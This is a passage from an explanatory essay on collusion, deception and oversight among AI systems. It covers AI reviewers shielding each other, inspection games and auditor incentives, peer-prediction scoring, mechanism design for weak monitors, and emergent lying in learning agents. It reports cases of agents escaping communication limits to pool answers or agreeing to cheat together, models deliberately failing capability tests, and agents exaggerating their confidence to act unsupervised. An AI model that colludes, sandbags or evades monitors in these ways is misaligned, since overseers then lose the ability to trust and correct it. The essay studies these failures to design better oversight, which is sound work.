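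Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Those who reject it argue that one reviewer's choice doesn't cause the other's, and that each reviewer does better by reporting, whatever the other has chosen. A reviewer that accepts this objection will report, and so will its copy.

Oversight depends on how models actually behave. *Liquid Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a 2025 experiment with public goods games, in which players pay into a shared pot that grows and is then divided among them. Each player does best by paying nothing, but all do better if everyone pays than if no one does. Models that knew they were playing against themselves cooperated much more. The post reports similar results from its author's own test of GPT Sol, a newer OpenAI model, but warns that the overall story is more complicated. Hiding the other player's identity might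 weaken the effect, as long as models can't recognise their own writing.

Shared aims are harder to deal with because they change the payoffs. If a checker values the success of the other system's plan more than any reward for reporting it, it will protect the plan in every round, whether or not it remembers earlier ones. Copies are likely to share whatever unwanted aims their training gave them, so using a copy as the checker could also lead to this kind of collusion.

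### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that developers can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems. He recalls that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, urged him to publish the idea around 1990. In his view, a group of systems can give trustworthy answers even though no single member deserves trust, much as companies use auditors and competing suppliers.

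According to Drexler, collusion is easier when the actors are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some refuse to join. It is also easier if they all know that these conditions hold. Developers should therefore use many different systems with conflicting objectives and few channels between them, have each make one-off decisions, tell each only what its task requires, and arrange things so that a single defector can expose the rest. Drexler thinks much of this is good engineering anyway, since varied proposals and independent critics also improve the answers.

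Adding critics helps only if they differ from one another. Suppose each of ten critics has a 30% chance of reporting a deceptive answer. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is still 30%. One honest report is enough only if the overseer can tell it from a false alarm, so Drexler's scheme, like debate, needs a judge who recognises a good objection.

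Current practice already breaks several of these conditions. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) points out that automated auditing pipelines use models from one family as both auditor and target. There are good reasons to do this, since a developer's own best model may be the most capable checker it has, and two copies of a model make evenly matched debaters.

Limits on communication have failed too. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that agents with read-only internet access found a way to write to an obscure German wiki, where they pooled answers. *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* (Santos Paulo, 2026) describes a later case in which agents that were supposed to work in isolation agreed to cheat together. Also, agents that keep notes and work through thousands of messages, as in the vending test, are not really making one-off decisions. Language models learn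 from much of the same text, so it is hard to keep them from inferring each other's likely situation.

Drexler's argument is therefore more convincing for systems that answer isolated questions, its original subject, than for long-running agents. Even separate training may not prevent collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that neither randomness nor independent training is a reliable main safeguard. Its evidence is that small models found collusive strategies despite randomness and instructions to the contrary. This is weaker evidence about models that different developers trained separately.

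Drexler's claim requires only one arrangement that works, while Yudkowsky says that any such arrangement will probably fail against sufficiently intelligent systems. Their main disagreement is about how well one system can predict another that it has never met. Yudkowsky thinks a system could reason about the code the other probably has, in which case cutting off communication between them might not prevent a deal. Drexler's conditions would make such prediction harder, but nobody has shown that they would make it impossible, or that real systems could predict each other this way.

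### Lessons from cartels

Companies that fix prices face the same problem as the two reviewers, because each could gain by betraying the others. Idowu and colleagues sort the rules governments use against price-fixing into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, changes to market design, and governance measures such as rotating staff. They then look for equivalents among AI agents.

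Offering leniency to the first member of a cartel to confess gives each member a reason to confess before the others. When European truck makers fixed prices, MAN revealed the cartel and escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other members the European Commission fined that year had to pay a total of €2.93 billion. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the first AI agent to report collusion and hand over its logs should likewise avoid punishment and keep its reward, and that later confessions should earn less. This could break up collusion between agents with separate interests, but it would do little against copies that expect to make the same choice, or against a checker that shares the other system's aims.

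Auction design also suggests letting AI reviewers report each other confidentially. In an open auction, cartel members can see a rival break the agreement and punish it immediately, whereas sealed bids let a member undercut the others before they notice. If a reviewer learns one round late that its partner has reported it, the partner collects 5 twice before retaliation starts, and the threshold for mutual shielding rises from 0.5 to √0.5, or about 0.71.

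Sanctions can work when the overseer can see the offence. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and co-authors of pricing agents that learned by trial and error. Penalising agents for charging more than the market average sharply reduced collusion, and large penalties almost eliminated it. But when a checker shields another system by not reporting it, the overseer has no equivalent of a high price to observe. It is also hard to tell whether two agents coordinated or arrived at the same profitable behaviour independently. A developer could evade a ban by changing a model slightly and releasing it under another name. Penalties that are too broad may also discourage agents from useful cooperation.

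Activation probes might detect collusion that leaves no trace in the agents' messages. They score nearly perfectly on existing tests, but *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) attributes most of that success to flaws in the tests. In some cases the monitor could see the outcome, and the probes mostly detected the instruction to collude. After the researchers controlled for these flaws, a probe trained on agents' free choices could still detect the decision to collude, but no monitor did so with a low rate of false alarms. Overseers have most reason to fear collusion that arises without any instruction, and the probes have not yet been tested on it.

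### Removing the motive

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, an essay from September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio attributes collusion to how developers train AI. In his account, models first learn to imitate text written by people with goals of their own. After reinforcement learning, they also keep acting as if the rewards were still coming. When several such agents have overlapping goals, working together is a rational way to achieve them. Bengio expects this behaviour to become more severe as models improve, unless developers change their training principles.

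*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, given the evidence. Developers would train it only to make its estimates more consistent, and would never adjust it based on the effects of its predictions in the world. The aim is a system with no stake in the outcome, which could predict that two agents will lie or make a deal without having any reason to join in. Ordinary code that people can inspect would carry out any actions, but only after the predictor had cleared them.

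In a 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio suggested using such systems as monitors that block dangerous outputs from untrusted agents. In the reviewer game, this would replace one of the players with a system that has no payoffs, so bribes and threats of retaliation would not work on it. It would also have no aims to share with the system it checks. Developers could use many copies without worrying that the copies would protect one another, though they would still make the same mistakes.

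This depends on training producing a predictor that is indifferent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that producing one requires changing only the training objective and the way the data is processed. Bengio and colleagues support the proposal with what they call semi-formal arguments, and say that a predictor trained this way is "highly unlikely to develop preferences at all". But it would learn from text written by people who have preferences, and it would have to be capable enough to understand what the agents it monitors are doing. If it did acquire aims of its own, the overseer would be relying on one more system that could collude.

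## The view that rewards can make honesty pay

Bengio proposes building an overseer that has no motives, whereas economists usually assume that everyone has motives and that nobody can observe them directly. As Bergemann, Koh and Morris point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), an auctioneer can raise money without understanding how bidders' brains produce their bids. Similarly, if an AI system responds consistently to rewards, an overseer might be able to reward honesty more than any other option without finding out what the system wants. Debate already tries to do this by rewarding debaters for exposing lies, and auditors and monitors also need a reason to do their work.

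### Why a harsher penalty may not reduce cheating

Economists model this problem with the inspection game. Suppose an AI agent's payoff is 0 for honest work, 1 for undetected cheating, and -4 if an AI auditor catches it cheating. The auditor loses 1 whenever it inspects and gains 10 for each catch, for a net gain of 9.

| | Auditor inspects | Auditor doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cheats | −4, 9 | 1, 0 |
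| Agent is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the auditor always inspects, the agent stays honest and the inspections are a waste. If the auditor then stops, the agent starts to cheat. As in the coin-report game, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, so that neither gains by switching. If the auditor inspects with probability *a* and the agent cheats with probability *c*, then

(1 − *a*) − 4*a* = 0, so *a* = 1/5, and

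10*c* − 1 = 0, so *c* = 1/10.

The auditor inspects 20% of the time and the agent cheats 10% of the time.

If the overseer now raises the penalty from 4 to 9, the agent cheats less at first. The auditor then catches too few cheats to make frequent inspection worthwhile, so it inspects less often. This continues until the auditor inspects only 10% of the time and the agent again cheats 10% of the time. The cheating rate returns to that level because it depends only on the auditor's costs and rewards, which haven't changed. Undetected cheating rises from 8% of tasks to 9%.

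To reduce cheating, the overseer has to change the auditor's payoffs. A reward of 20 for each catch would halve the cheating rate to 5%, provided the two systems don't stage offences to collect it. The overseer could also set the auditor's reward at 2.5 times the penalty for cheating, so that raising the penalty from 4 to 9 would cut cheating from 10% to about 4%.

This result began as a puzzle about human crime. Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, modelled crime as a game between criminals and the police. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, gives the general rule that when both sides try to outsmart each other, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour.

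People don't follow the theory exactly. Rauhut (2009) tested it on 196 people, some of whom could steal money from each other while others could pay to catch them. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) concludes from laboratory experiments that harsher punishment does deter people, because they reason less strategically than the theory assumes. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) argues that modelling how strategies spread in a finite population also resolves the puzzle. So the prediction may fit AI systems that anticipate each other well, but not those still learning by trial and error.

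### Training an auditor to keep checking

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to the training of language models. In their version the auditor may also lose something for a false alarm. The share of honest work in equilibrium is then

(reward for a catch − cost of inspecting) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm).

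With the numbers above and no penalty for false alarms, this is 9/10, so the agent cheats 10% of the time. A penalty of 5 reduces it to 9/15, so the agent cheats 40% of the time. This seemingly prudent penalty increases cheating because it makes the auditor reluctant to inspect, and the agent takes advantage of that.

An overseer would prefer honest work with few inspections, but this is not an equilibrium, because the agent would eventually start to cheat. Since models change gradually during training, Agarwal and colleagues suggest adjusting the rewards as training goes on to keep both models near this preferred behaviour.

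They tried this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small openly available model. One copy, the solver, either wrote a program for a given problem or declined. The other, the auditor, either wrote a test that it expected the program to fail or let the program pass. After each round of training, a controller scored the pair on problems kept out of training: 1 for a correct program that the auditor let pass, 0.5 for a caught bug, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug. The controller then chose the next round's rewards from eight options, favouring those that had worked well.

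Over 80 rounds, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of the solver's responses. Their share stayed at about 60% in two runs with fixed rewards, and ended at 62.2% when the researchers trained the solver alone. The method also worked with a smaller auditor of 3 billion parameters, which matters if developers want weaker models to check stronger ones.

Much of the improvement came from the solver declining difficult problems. It chose them fairly well. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the problems it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems. On a separate set of programming problems, it gave wrong programs 57% of the time, compared with 84% for a solver trained with fixed rewards. But it declined so often that it also solved fewer problems than that solver and did worse on the overall scale.

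In one of the fixed-reward runs, the auditor nearly stopped auditing, letting 99.7% of programs pass midway through training. Agarwal and colleagues use the inspection game to argue that checking became less worthwhile because the solver improved. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of responses to the held-out problems were still wrong programs at the end of the run, which should have left plenty for a good auditor to catch. The auditor may have been too poor at writing tests to gain reward by checking, or it may have stopped checking too early in training to learn that checking could be rewarded.

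The experiment shows that rewards can change how two models work together, but it provides little evidence about deception. A wrong program is usually just a mistake, and each result comes from a single training run. The controller could also run real tests to find out which programs worked, but overseers need help most when they have no such tests.

For those cases, Agarwal and colleagues propose random review. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a fixed share of the rest, chosen after both models have finished. If the judge finds an error the auditor let through, both the solver and the auditor can lose reward. An auditor can therefore no longer hide errors from the overseer by never flagging anything.

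Harsher penalties work under this scheme because the auditor can't reduce the rate of random review. Suppose the auditor flags nothing and the judge is always right. If cheating gains 1 when it goes uncaught and loses 4 when caught, reviewing slightly more than 20% of answers makes it unprofitable. With a loss of 99, slightly more than 1% is enough. However, the judge has to punish wrong answers more often than right ones. If the auditor mostly flags correct answers and the judge makes mistakes, honest work could become the riskier choice.

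### Abilities can be hidden but not faked

An overseer may also not know what an AI system is capable of. Bergemann and colleagues approach this problem through mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that work even when the people following them have private information and their own interests. They start from the fact that an AI can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose but can't pass a test that is beyond it.

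Suppose an AI decides what share of a budget to spend. The right share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the AI learns what it is. A biased AI would spend more than the right share, so the developer sets a limit. The best limit is 0.9 if the AI would overspend by 0.1, and 0.6 if it would overspend by 0.4.

Now suppose the developer tests a weaker and a stronger model before setting their limits. If the stronger model is more biased, the developer would like to give it the limit of 0.6. But the stronger model can deliberately fail the test and get 0.9 instead. The developer's best option is then to set the same limit for both, so the test doesn't help.

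If the weaker model is the more biased one, the test lets the developer do as well as if it had known each model's abilities and bias from the start. The weaker model would gain from the looser limit, but it can't pass the test to get it.

AI companies' safety policies often impose stricter conditions on models that do well on tests of dangerous abilities. By this argument, such policies give a capable model a reason to do badly whenever a low score brings more freedom. The model has the same reason to do badly when an automated auditor measures its abilities, however good the auditor's questions are.

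### Scoring one agent's report against another's

Bergemann and colleagues compare an AI's report with another agent's to find out what the AI knows about a particular case. Their example has two types of agent, H and L, which could describe two AI reviewers checking a program before its release. A reviewer that finds a flaw is type L, and one that finds nothing is type H. Half the time the program is safe and neither reviewer finds a flaw. Otherwise it has a flaw that exactly one of them finds. Both prefer to approve the program whether or not it is safe.

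A reviewer that finds nothing can infer a 2/3 chance that the other also found nothing, and a reviewer that finds the flaw knows that the other missed it. The overseer knows this too, so it can treat each report as a prediction of the other. A report of H predicts H with probability 2/3 and L with probability 1/3, while a report of L predicts H with certainty.

The score is twice the probability given to what the other agent reported, minus the sum of the squares of both probabilities. For example, if both report H, each gets 2 × 2/3 − (4/9 + 1/9) = 7/9.

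| | Other reports H | Other reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the other reviewer is honest, a type H reviewer expects

- (2/3 × 7/9) + (1/3 × 1/9) = 5/9 for the truth, and
- (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −1) = 1/3 for lying.

A type L reviewer gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying, so each type gets 2/9 more by telling the truth. The overseer also adjusts the rewards to cancel the reviewers' preference for approval, and forbids them to act against its decision. It then releases the program only if both reviewers report H, and its decision is always correct.

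If the reviewers agree in advance to always report H, a case Bergemann and colleagues don't calculate, the same table gives each of them 7/9 every time. Honest reviewers are type H three quarters of the time, so they average (3/4 × 5/9) + (1/4 × 1) = 2/3. The agreement therefore rewards both of them more than honesty does, and the overseer releases every flawed program. But either reviewer could gain by breaking the agreement, because a reviewer who reports L while the other reports H gets 1.

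Bergemann and colleagues prove that an overseer can use this method to bring about any behaviour the agents are capable of, as long as different types hold different beliefs about one another and the rewards can be large enough.

### Peer prediction with language models

The overseer in that example knew exactly what each type of reviewer would believe. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) avoids requiring this knowledge by using a form of peer prediction in which another language model, called the expert, makes the predictions.

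Two models answer the same question. The expert estimates how likely the second model's answer is, first without seeing the first model's answer and then after reading it. The first model's score is

log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading).

An answer that raises the probability from 10% to 40% scores about 1.4, and one that lowers it from 10% to 5% scores about −0.7. The models take turns in both roles. A true and informative answer tends to score well because it tells the expert something about the question that other informed models also know.

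If everyone starts with the same beliefs about which answers are likely to go together, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average reward. Real models don't have identical beliefs, but Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still close to the best strategy if there are many participants and experts and their beliefs are a representative sample of the same population.

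To test the method in training, they first made Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of the ordinary Llama model answer questions, with one copy told to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller. Finally, they took the model they had made less truthful and trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

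This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. It worked better than asking a model to judge the answers directly, even one with 7 billion parameters.

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. It even tended to work better as the gap grew. The researchers' explanation is that a strong expert can often work out the answer by itself, so it learns little from another model's answer. A weak expert has to rely on that answer, so a misleading one harms its prediction much more and scores much lower.

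The results varied a lot with the combination of models and the subject. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, an honest copy of Qwen2.5-3B outscored a deceptive copy on 80% of questions. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert, an honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B outscored a deceptive copy on only 44%, which is below chance. Average scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so less accurate answers tended to get higher scores.

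Most of the deceptive models had been instructed to deceive. The researchers repeated the test with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, and again weaker experts did better. But none of the deceptive models was trying to get a high peer-prediction score, as a model trying to deceive its overseers might.

### A weak monitor and a strong actor

Peer prediction treats the participants alike, but Bergemann and colleagues also model a weak monitor overseeing a stronger AI, the actor, and ask how much power the monitor should have. Suppose the actor again decides what share of a budget to spend, and only the actor learns the right share. The monitor can tell how biased the actor is, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but the monitor has a bias of its own. The human's loss is the square of the difference between the share the actor spends and the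 right share.

The human can give the monitor one of three powers:

- It can approve or reject the actor. After a rejection, the human spends half the budget, which gives an average loss of about 0.083.
- It can choose which amounts the actor may spend.
- It can set the actor's rewards for spending different amounts.

If the monitor would like to overspend by 0.1, the human's average losses are as follows.

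| Monitor's power | Actor overspends by 0.3 | Actor is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0.09 | 0 |
| Choose permitted amounts | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Set rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the monitor approves the biased actor even though rejecting it would be slightly better for the human. The monitor also prefers overspending, so the actor's choices are only 0.2 away from the amount the monitor prefers. If the monitor can choose which amounts to permit, it sets a limit of 0.9, although 0.7 would be best for the human. If it can set rewards, it gets the actor to spend exactly the amount it prefers, which is always 0.1 too much.

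More power lets the monitor correct a biased actor, but also lets it spoil the work of a good one. With these numbers, simple approval is best if the chance that the actor is biased is below about 9%. Between about 9% and 12%, the monitor should choose the permitted amounts, and above about 12% it should set the rewards.

Bergemann and colleagues also design rewards that remove all of the monitor's influence. The monitor reports the actor's bias, and the rewards cancel the reported bias. A monitor that wants overspending would normally understate the bias. To prevent this, the rewards also allow an extreme action, such as spending 1.6 times the budget, which the actor finds attractive only if the monitor has understated the actor's bias.

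For example, suppose the monitor reports that the actor's bias is 0.2 when it is really 0.3. The actor then overspends by 0.1, the monitor's preferred amount, except when the right share is above 0.9, when its spending jumps to 1.6. Those jumps raise the monitor's average loss to about 0.03, compared with 0.01 if it reports truthfully. A second extreme action, in the opposite direction, deters the monitor from overstating the actor's bias. The human needs to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias.

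This works if the monitor can measure the actor's bias perfectly. If it honestly mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0.2, the actor makes the same jumps and the human's loss is about 0.05. Without the extreme option, the loss from the same mistake would be only 0.01. A real monitor would rely on imperfect evidence, such as written reasoning, so it could set off the punishment by accident.

Another of their designs uses no monitor. Two actors with opposite biases do the same task, and each one's reward depends on the difference between their choices. In equilibrium that difference reveals how biased they are, and the rewards then correct for it. If one wants to overspend by 0.3 and the other to underspend by 0.3, suitable rewards can reduce each error to 0.03 or less. But the designer has to know in advance how one actor's bias depends on the other's. Two copies of one model would probably have the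 same bias, so the scheme wouldn't apply to them.

### Where the guarantees stop

To score reports as Bergemann and colleagues do, the overseer must know what each type of agent believes about the others, and those beliefs must differ between types. An AI that wants to deceive and one that doesn't may expect the same reports from their peers, and then no score based on those expectations can tell them apart.

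If the two types' beliefs differ only slightly, the rewards may have to be very large. In the example with two reviewers, one type gives a 2/3 chance that the other reviewer will report H, and the other type is certain of it. If an agent could gain 1 by lying, multiplying the scores by 4.5 would be enough to deter it. If the two beliefs were 67% and 68%, the scores would have to be multiplied by 5,000. Developers can make a number in a training program as large as they like, but a larger number won't necessarily outweigh the AI's other aims.

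*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows how other aims can interfere with honest reporting. It considers agents that report how confident they are and may act without approval if their confidence is high enough. Suppose an agent needs to report 90% to act alone, but its true chance of success is 70%. If the penalty is the square of its error, it loses 0.2² = 0.04 by exaggerating, so it will exaggerate if acting alone is worth more than that. Making the penalty 100 times larger raises the loss to 4. But an agent whose true chance is 85% would then lose only 0.25 by exaggerating, and might still do it.

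Lovén and colleagues prove that when an agent can't do some tasks reliably, it can't be maximally helpful, report its confidence honestly and have full autonomy all at once. Their experiments with language models supported the prediction that agents would exaggerate their confidence. One remedy they identify is to separate the roles of actor and monitor. A monitor that gains nothing from the actor's freedom has less reason to exaggerate how safe the actor is, though it may have other reasons to mislead.

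The guarantees in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* also assume a static model, in which the overseer sets the rules once and never changes them. Developers do change their rules when they learn something new, and an AI that expects an honest report to bring stricter rules later has a reason to lie that the model leaves out. The model also leaves out repeated interaction. If there were at least a two in three chance of another round, the two reviewers could sustain an agreement always to report H, because each could threaten to go back to honest reporting if the other broke it.

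Even in a single round, the theory of Bergemann and colleagues protects only against an agent that changes its strategy alone. They show that honesty is one equilibrium, not that it is the only one, and they leave preventing collusion to future work. Qiu and colleagues also prove nothing about participants that lie together, but they did vary the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With Mistral-7B as the expert, one deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher.

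A much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, did better. It still favoured honesty when two of the four models were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three were. The tests told the deceptive models to deceive, but not to coordinate their answers. Coordinated false answers would be easier to predict from one another, and the method rewards answers that are predictable in this way.

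## Does deception arise in agents trained only for reward?

A language model is trained on text that includes many examples of people lying, so when it misleads another system it may be copying them. Agents that start with random behaviour and no language have no such examples, so if they come to send false signals, the cause must be their rewards and their situation. Researchers can change these one at a time, for instance by letting agents share a reward or by stopping the receivers from learning.

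### How much a biased adviser can say

The coin-report game covered only fully shared and fully opposed interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a sender can credibly tell a receiver when their interests partly overlap and the messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect either party's payoff.

In a variant of the previous section's budget example, the AI only advises and a human decides what to spend. Only the AI knows the right share, θ. The human wants to spend θ, but the AI wants the human to spend θ + *b*, where *b* is the AI's bias. As before, θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share spent and the share it wanted.

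With a bias of 0.1, the adviser would not keep reporting exact figures honestly. If the human believed them, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. The human would learn to subtract 0.1, and the adviser would then add more.

A vaguer message can survive. Suppose the adviser says only "low" when θ is below a cut-off *x*, and "high" when it is above. After "low" the human spends the middle of the lower range, *x*/2, and after "high" the middle of the upper range, (1 + *x*)/2. When θ is exactly *x*, the adviser must have no reason to prefer either message, so the amount it wants has to lie halfway between the two:

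*x* + *b* = ½ [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], so *x* = ½ − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the human spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An adviser that knows θ is 0.2 would like the human to spend 0.3. Since 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is, the adviser truthfully says "low".

The adviser can't credibly say anything more precise. By the same reasoning, when there are several ranges, each is 4*b* wider than the one below it. At a bias of 0.1, three ranges would need a total width of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the total available is 1. An adviser with a bias of 0.01 can distinguish seven ranges. At a bias of 0.25 the cut-off reaches 0, and at that bias or higher, messages carry no information.

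Distrust leaves both sides worse off. With a bias of 0.1, the human's average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if the human ignored the adviser and 0 if the human knew the truth. The adviser's average loss is about 0.041. It would be only 0.01 if the adviser could commit to reporting θ exactly, but cheap talk doesn't allow such a commitment.

Nobody is deceived in this equilibrium, because both messages are true and the human draws the right conclusion from each. In theory, then, messages become vaguer and eventually uninformative as interests diverge, and a lie works only on a receiver who hasn't yet adjusted to the sender's motives. As in the coin-report game, uninformative messages are also an equilibrium even when interests are fully shared.

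### Learning agents and the same limit

In most early experiments with neural networks, self-interested agents did not learn to communicate through messages. A survey by Lazaridou and Baroni, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), describes a negotiation game in which agents could make formal proposals and also exchange free messages. When each agent learned to maximise its own reward, they coordinated only through the proposals. Another group got similar results in games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off.

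In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Noukhovitch and colleagues tested agents whose interests ranged from shared to opposed. In their version of the sender-receiver game, the receiver picks a point on a circle, and the two agents have targets a fixed angle apart. The targets are the same point at 0° and opposite points at 180°. Both agents learned by standard reinforcement learning. The messages carried less information as the angle grew, and almost none at 120° and above.

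The sender may give up because, once the bias is above 90°, telling the truth leaves it worse off than staying silent. A receiver that learns the truth goes to its own target, whose distance from the sender's target equals the bias, while a receiver that guesses blindly lands 90° from the sender's target on average.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also distinguish communication, which benefits both sides, from manipulation, which benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. A common way to measure communication is to silence an agent and see how much the others' behaviour changes, but this does not separate the two, because a successful lie changes behaviour just as an honest warning does. When the researchers returned to the negotiation game, they found that the agents came to use messages only if both gained from them.

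Agents could deceive in these games, but they were not rewarded specifically for doing so. The receivers kept learning throughout, and the usual result was less communication, as the theory predicts.

### Robots that drew rivals away from food

Lies did appear when receivers had first learned to follow a useful signal. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) bred simulated robots over 500 generations. Groups of ten searched an arena three metres square for food. The food and a poison source both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. It gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost a point for the same time at the poison.

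Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not directly raise or lower its score. But only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot could gain by keeping others at a distance.

A robot's genes set the strengths of the 30 connections in its neural network. The first generation had random genes, and each later generation inherited the genes of successful robots, with some mutation and mixing. The researchers varied whether the ten robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether they bred from the best individuals or from everyone in the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times.

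False signalling evolved only among unrelated robots selected on their individual scores. These robots tended to light up far from the food, and their colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled. The robots still moved towards blue light in 17 of the 20 runs.

Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots became attracted to blue light before they began to deceive. Early robots flashed blue at random, and as they got better at finding food they gathered around it, which made that area the brightest. Following the light therefore helped robots find food, and only once they followed it could a robot benefit by flashing away from the food. In a separate experiment, robots that could flash only at random also became attracted to blue light. In the original experiment the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, so the robots seeing the light were adapting,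 but slowly.

A network with 30 connections has little capacity to represent what another robot believes. The behaviour is deceptive in the functional sense used in biology, and is closer to an opossum's reflex of playing dead than to a planned lie.

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) tracked this process over generations of unrelated robots selected individually. The robots' light gave the most information about the direction of the food in generation 16. The robots then became less and less likely to emit light near food, and most of that information had disappeared by about generation 46. This is concealment more than lying, because a robot that emits no light isn't sending a false signal.

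The concealment never became complete. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. As the light became less informative, the robots followed it less, so a robot that lit up near food attracted fewer others and lost less. Selection against lighting up near food therefore weakened until random mutations balanced it.

Mitri and colleagues checked the role of mutation by cutting its rate a hundredfold halfway through the experiment. The robots then lit up near food 8% of the time instead of 12%. But more of them found the food and stayed there, so the total light still revealed about as much about the food's location as before. Robots can switch off their lights near food, but they can't as easily hide that they have gathered there.

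Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, give a more general reason why useful signals tend to come before false ones. An untrained speaker sends random messages, so a listener has no reason to respond to them. While the listener responds at random, the speaker has no reason to say anything in particular. But if some signals come from a reliable outside source and the listener can't tell which, it learns to respond to all of them, and the speaker can then trigger the same response by imitating the reliable ones.

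Cope and McBurney use this to help cooperative agents learn to communicate. Deceivers in nature exploit it too. Certain spiders, for example, attract male moths by imitating the scent of a female. For the robots, the reliable source was the early glow around the food.

### A selfish agent in a trusting team

*The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) trained a team of simulated agents to maximise their total reward. The agents learned to exchange honest messages, which were lists of numbers whose meaning they developed in training. The experiment then replaced one agent with a possible liar, which learned to maximise only its own reward while the rest of the team stayed fixed.

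In the coverage task, six agents explored a grid and earned a reward for each cell that no agent had visited. In split coverage, only cells in one half of the grid counted. In path planning, 16 agents travelled to separate goals, and no two could occupy the same cell. The table gives the average reward per agent.

| | Coverage | Split coverage | Path planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team before the selfish agent joins | 67.1 | 52.9 | 29.1 |
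| Team with a selfish agent that sends messages | 45.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 |
| Team after retraining | 60.8 | 50.8 | 27.1 |
| Selfish agent that can't send messages | 45.5 | 27.6 | 17.8 |
| Selfish agent that sends messages | 103.7 | 90.9 | 37.7 |
| Selfish agent after the team retrains | 32.9 | 10.4 | 5.6 |

Sending messages raised the selfish agent's reward by between 112% and 229%. To interpret the messages, the researchers trained another network to take a cooperative agent's message and reconstruct what that agent had seen. When they applied this network to the selfish agent's messages, it produced false maps of the area already covered. The teammates' own estimates of the covered area also became wrong, so the false maps were probably not just the result of the network misreading an unfamiliar code.

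The selfish agent was not rewarded for sending false messages as such. Blumenkamp and Prorok point out that it was not designed as an adversary and merely disregarded what happened to the others. Competition also mattered. When they put the agents in separate areas, where none could take another's cells, being able to send messages made no difference to performance.

The set-up made lying unusually easy to learn. The selfish agent's teammates couldn't adapt, and its learning method could trace how each small change in its messages altered what they did. An agent learning only from its own successes and failures would have much less information to learn from.

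Once the team resumed training, it recovered most of its losses. The selfish agent's average score fell below what it had earned without messages, although its scores varied widely between episodes, especially in path planning. Blumenkamp and Prorok did not train both sides at once, leaving that for future work.

Vieira and Fontanari let both sides adapt in their model of the coin-report game with opposed interests. The sender doesn't have to discover lying, because it is one of the sender's two options and benefits the sender whenever the receiver believes it. Players in the role with less at stake have an advantage because they copy successful peers more slowly. Players in the faster role soon all settle on one strategy, and the slower role can exploit this because nobody in the model can reinvent a strategy that has died out.

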